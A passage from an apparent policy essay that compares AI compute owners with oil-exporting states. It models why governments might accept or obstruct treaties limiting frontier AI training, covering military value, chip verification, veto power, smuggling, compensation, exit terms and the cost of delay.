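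A government's belief in this danger can outweigh almost any financial stake. Suppose a country produces $1 trillion a year, and its government would give up ten years of output to avoid an AI catastrophe. A treaty that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth $100 billion to it, more than the $87 billion loss on its chips. If the government thinks the reduction is ten points, the treaty is worth $1 trillion. If it thinks the reduction is one in 10,000, the treaty is worth only $1 billion, and the government will treat it much as Saudi Arabia treated Kyoto.

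Expert opinion doesn't narrow this range much. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put it lower. Governments also argued about climate science, but by 1995 most of them accepted a shared assessment, and later temperature measurements continued to support it. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so people can more easily disagree about the risk in good faith, and an owner can more easily believe what suits its investments.

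Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty would also deprive countries of the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines and faster growth. Oil importers can switch to solar panels and electric cars, but nobody can offer a substitute for a more capable AI model that does not yet exist.

Free riding could explain a good deal about small owners of compute, though it explains little about Saudi Arabia. A small country would get most of the safety from an agreement between the largest AI powers whether or not it joined. It could then collect B without accepting L, as long as its own data centres did not host the dangerous training.

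### Military value

Oil has military uses too. Yew and colleagues reproduce a 1942 "War Map" on which Esso, now part of ExxonMobil, showed how oil transport was "key to victory". But no climate treaty has put any army at risk of running out of fuel, and Saudi Arabia would not give Iran a new weapon by selling less oil. Advanced AI may help a country break into networks, plan operations and design weapons, so a government that stops developing it has to worry about whether its rivals have stopped too.

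The model needs another term for this, M, the military advantage a government expects to lose:

p(L + M − B − S) − C > 0

M depends on whether the other side keeps its word. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries pause and each can check on the other, neither gains on its rival and M may be close to zero, although the leading country gives up the chance to extend its lead.

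Compliance with a treaty on AI compute would be difficult to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide something. Meters built into the chips would need 18 months to four more years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough. Until such devices exist, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

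Oil is easier to check than AI compute, since tankers are large and barrels can be counted without knowing what the buyer does with them. Public ownership could make inspecting compute harder still, because a government may be willing to let foreign inspectors into a commercial data centre but not into one that also serves its army or intelligence agencies. However, a government can order a company it owns to admit inspectors, while a private company might challenge the order in court.

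### Who could stop an agreement

In the climate talks, two or three objectors among nearly 200 parties can block a text. Scher and colleagues instead propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council. Its first members would be the United States and China, so Saudi Arabia would have no more formal power over the first version than Tuvalu. The council could admit other states with significant power over AI development, but the draft deliberately limits the number of parties needed to change the rules.

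Miotti's draft is closer to the climate treaties. Any state could join, and the parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold. The articles on these meetings and on changes to the threshold include no voting rule, the same omission that let OPEC countries insist on consensus in the climate talks after 1995. Miotti would eventually let an international agency adjust the threshold, but the parties would first have to negotiate its creation.

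AI chips are concentrated in a few countries and companies. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, China about 10 percent and all other countries the remaining 18 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

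Either the United States or China could prevent a deal of this kind by staying away, but almost no other state could. The American government has the most power to obstruct and owns very little compute, whereas the petrostate precedent would lead us to look for obstruction from states with large public stakes.

Opponents of a limit would also have powerful allies in the United States. A formal treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and the companies that own most of the world's compute could lobby against it there. The Global Climate Coalition did the same against Kyoto.

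### Computing outside the agreement

A minor investor could not veto a deal between the United States and China, but it could host the training that the deal prohibits. This matters more for compute than for oil, because a country with 0.2 percent of the world's compute could defeat the purpose of a training cap, while a country that produces the same share of the world's oil and ignores a climate treaty does harm roughly in proportion to its output.

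The United States has authorised the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips. Even if each were no faster than an H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran at 40 percent of its top speed, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 20 hours. A run of that size would not produce a frontier model, but the same chips could do about 200 times as much computing in six months. Still, 35,000 H100s are only around 0.2 percent of the 16 million or so that Epoch AI estimates were in operation at the end of 2025.

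The host would take a large risk. Saudi delegates lost little by obstructing climate talks for thirty years, so C was small. Scher and colleagues propose cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refuse to join their proposed agreement, then imposing sanctions and visa bans. If a government kept working towards superintelligence, members could take other steps to disrupt the project. Saudi Arabia's Humain relies on American licences for its next chips and on American companies for repairs and software. For such a state, C could exceed everything it hoped to earn.

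However, smugglers do get around export controls. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That would be nearly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s. But China, one of the two leading powers, was trying to get around the controls at the time. A coalition that included both China and the United States would face fewer buyers with the money and skill to organise smuggling on that scale.

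### Payment and exit

Compensation is more realistic for compute than for oil because the sums are smaller. In the earlier example, one oil exporter would have needed $257 billion to accept a treaty. Buying out Humain's 35,000 chips would cost about $1.1 billion at the H100 price. Even if newer models cost three times as much, a few large economies could easily share the bill.

A standing offer to buy out chips would also encourage governments to acquire more of them. Nobody can create an oilfield to be paid for leaving it alone, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months. The buyers would therefore have to restrict the offer to chips installed before a fixed date.

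Access to existing models could replace money. Scher and colleagues would attract reluctant states with security guarantees and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, and Miotti's draft commits its members to sharing the benefits of safe AI. This suits countries that mainly fear being left behind, but it does not help a government that bought its own data centres to stop depending on foreigners. That government would have to trust the United States and China to still be providing access in ten years, much as an oil exporter would have to trust foreign treasuries to keep paying.

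A temporary ban could hurt a compute owner more than an oil exporter. Oil left unsold for five years can still be sold afterwards, but a chip left idle that long loses most of its value. A ban only on training would do less damage, because the owner could still earn money by using the chips for other work.

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked at the exit terms of treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None included conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke chose this notice period so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began building a large data centre.

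Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard at meeting the conditions for lifting a limit, whether or not the danger has passed. If the agreement expires on a set date, they can prepare for a rush of development the day after. Governments that own compute would have the same motive, and they would also have a vote. Saudi Arabia kept obstructing after the Paris Agreement, during the talks on the agreement's rules. The rules for relaxing a training cap would matter even more to a compute owner than reporting rules did to an oil exporter.

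### The cost of delay

Petrostates obstructing climate treaties have mostly sought delay, which would protect a compute owner more completely than an oil exporter. In the example, starting the treaty a year late without moving its end date saves either owner about $19 billion, which is 6 percent of the oil exporter's loss but 22 percent of the compute owner's loss on five-year chips. If talks on a limit lasted five years, every chip installed at the start would have reached the end of its life by the time the talks ended.

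Delay could also make an agreement on AI compute impossible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to watch for clusters a third as large after one year and a ninth as large after two. New chips can be tracked for now because only a few companies make them, but Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the monitoring devices. In climate negotiations, losing a decade means more warming and a harder task, but negotiators can still count emissions.

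In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long a pause could hold between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. Both stop advancing their models, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, which gives the leader time to find out and respond. After two years, it would need less than six months because it would have far more compute. As the warning time shrinks, each side needs more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of the agreement.

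| Case in Gan's example | Month until which both countries would still choose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 |
| Both also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Basic case, with monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Basic case, with monitoring at twice the cost | Cooperation never starts |

Gan describes these dates as illustrations that depend on assumed values, and the model leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets. The dates still imply a much shorter period than the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses as a test.

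Letting compute owners keep buying chips and running existing models is the easiest way to win their support for a limit, but in Gan's model, growth in compute shortens the life of the agreement. Stopping that growth would make the agreement last longer and existing chips more valuable, but it would disadvantage every country that has not yet bought its share.

### Which differences matter most

The table starts with the oil exporter, which could gain $257 billion by blocking a treaty, and changes one term at a time. It lists the differences roughly in order of how much they change the prediction.

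| Difference from oil | Effect in the example | Could it reverse the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| A few states decide | p falls almost to zero for a minor investor | Yes, for every state except the leading two |
| Belief in the danger | B ranges from $1 billion to $1 trillion | Yes, in either direction |
| Military value | Adds M, which nobody can price | Yes, towards resistance |
| Type of limit | L ranges from $87 billion to less than zero | Yes, towards acceptance |
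| Shorter asset life | The gain from blocking falls from $257 billion to $37 billion | Only if p is small or C is large |
| A 10 percent shareholding | Raises the government's loss from $18 billion to $25 billion | Only in close cases |

The order of the first three depends on the country. The United States and China have more power to obstruct because there are so few decision-makers. Their beliefs about the danger and about each other should therefore decide the outcome, and their shares in chip companies would hardly affect it. For Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the lack of a veto and the need for American chips come first.

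The last row would move up for a state that owned an entire AI company and depended on its income. No country does yet. Saudi Arabia could get closer if Humain grows as oil revenue declines, but it would have to replace the company's chips every few years, and the United States would still decide whether it could buy them.
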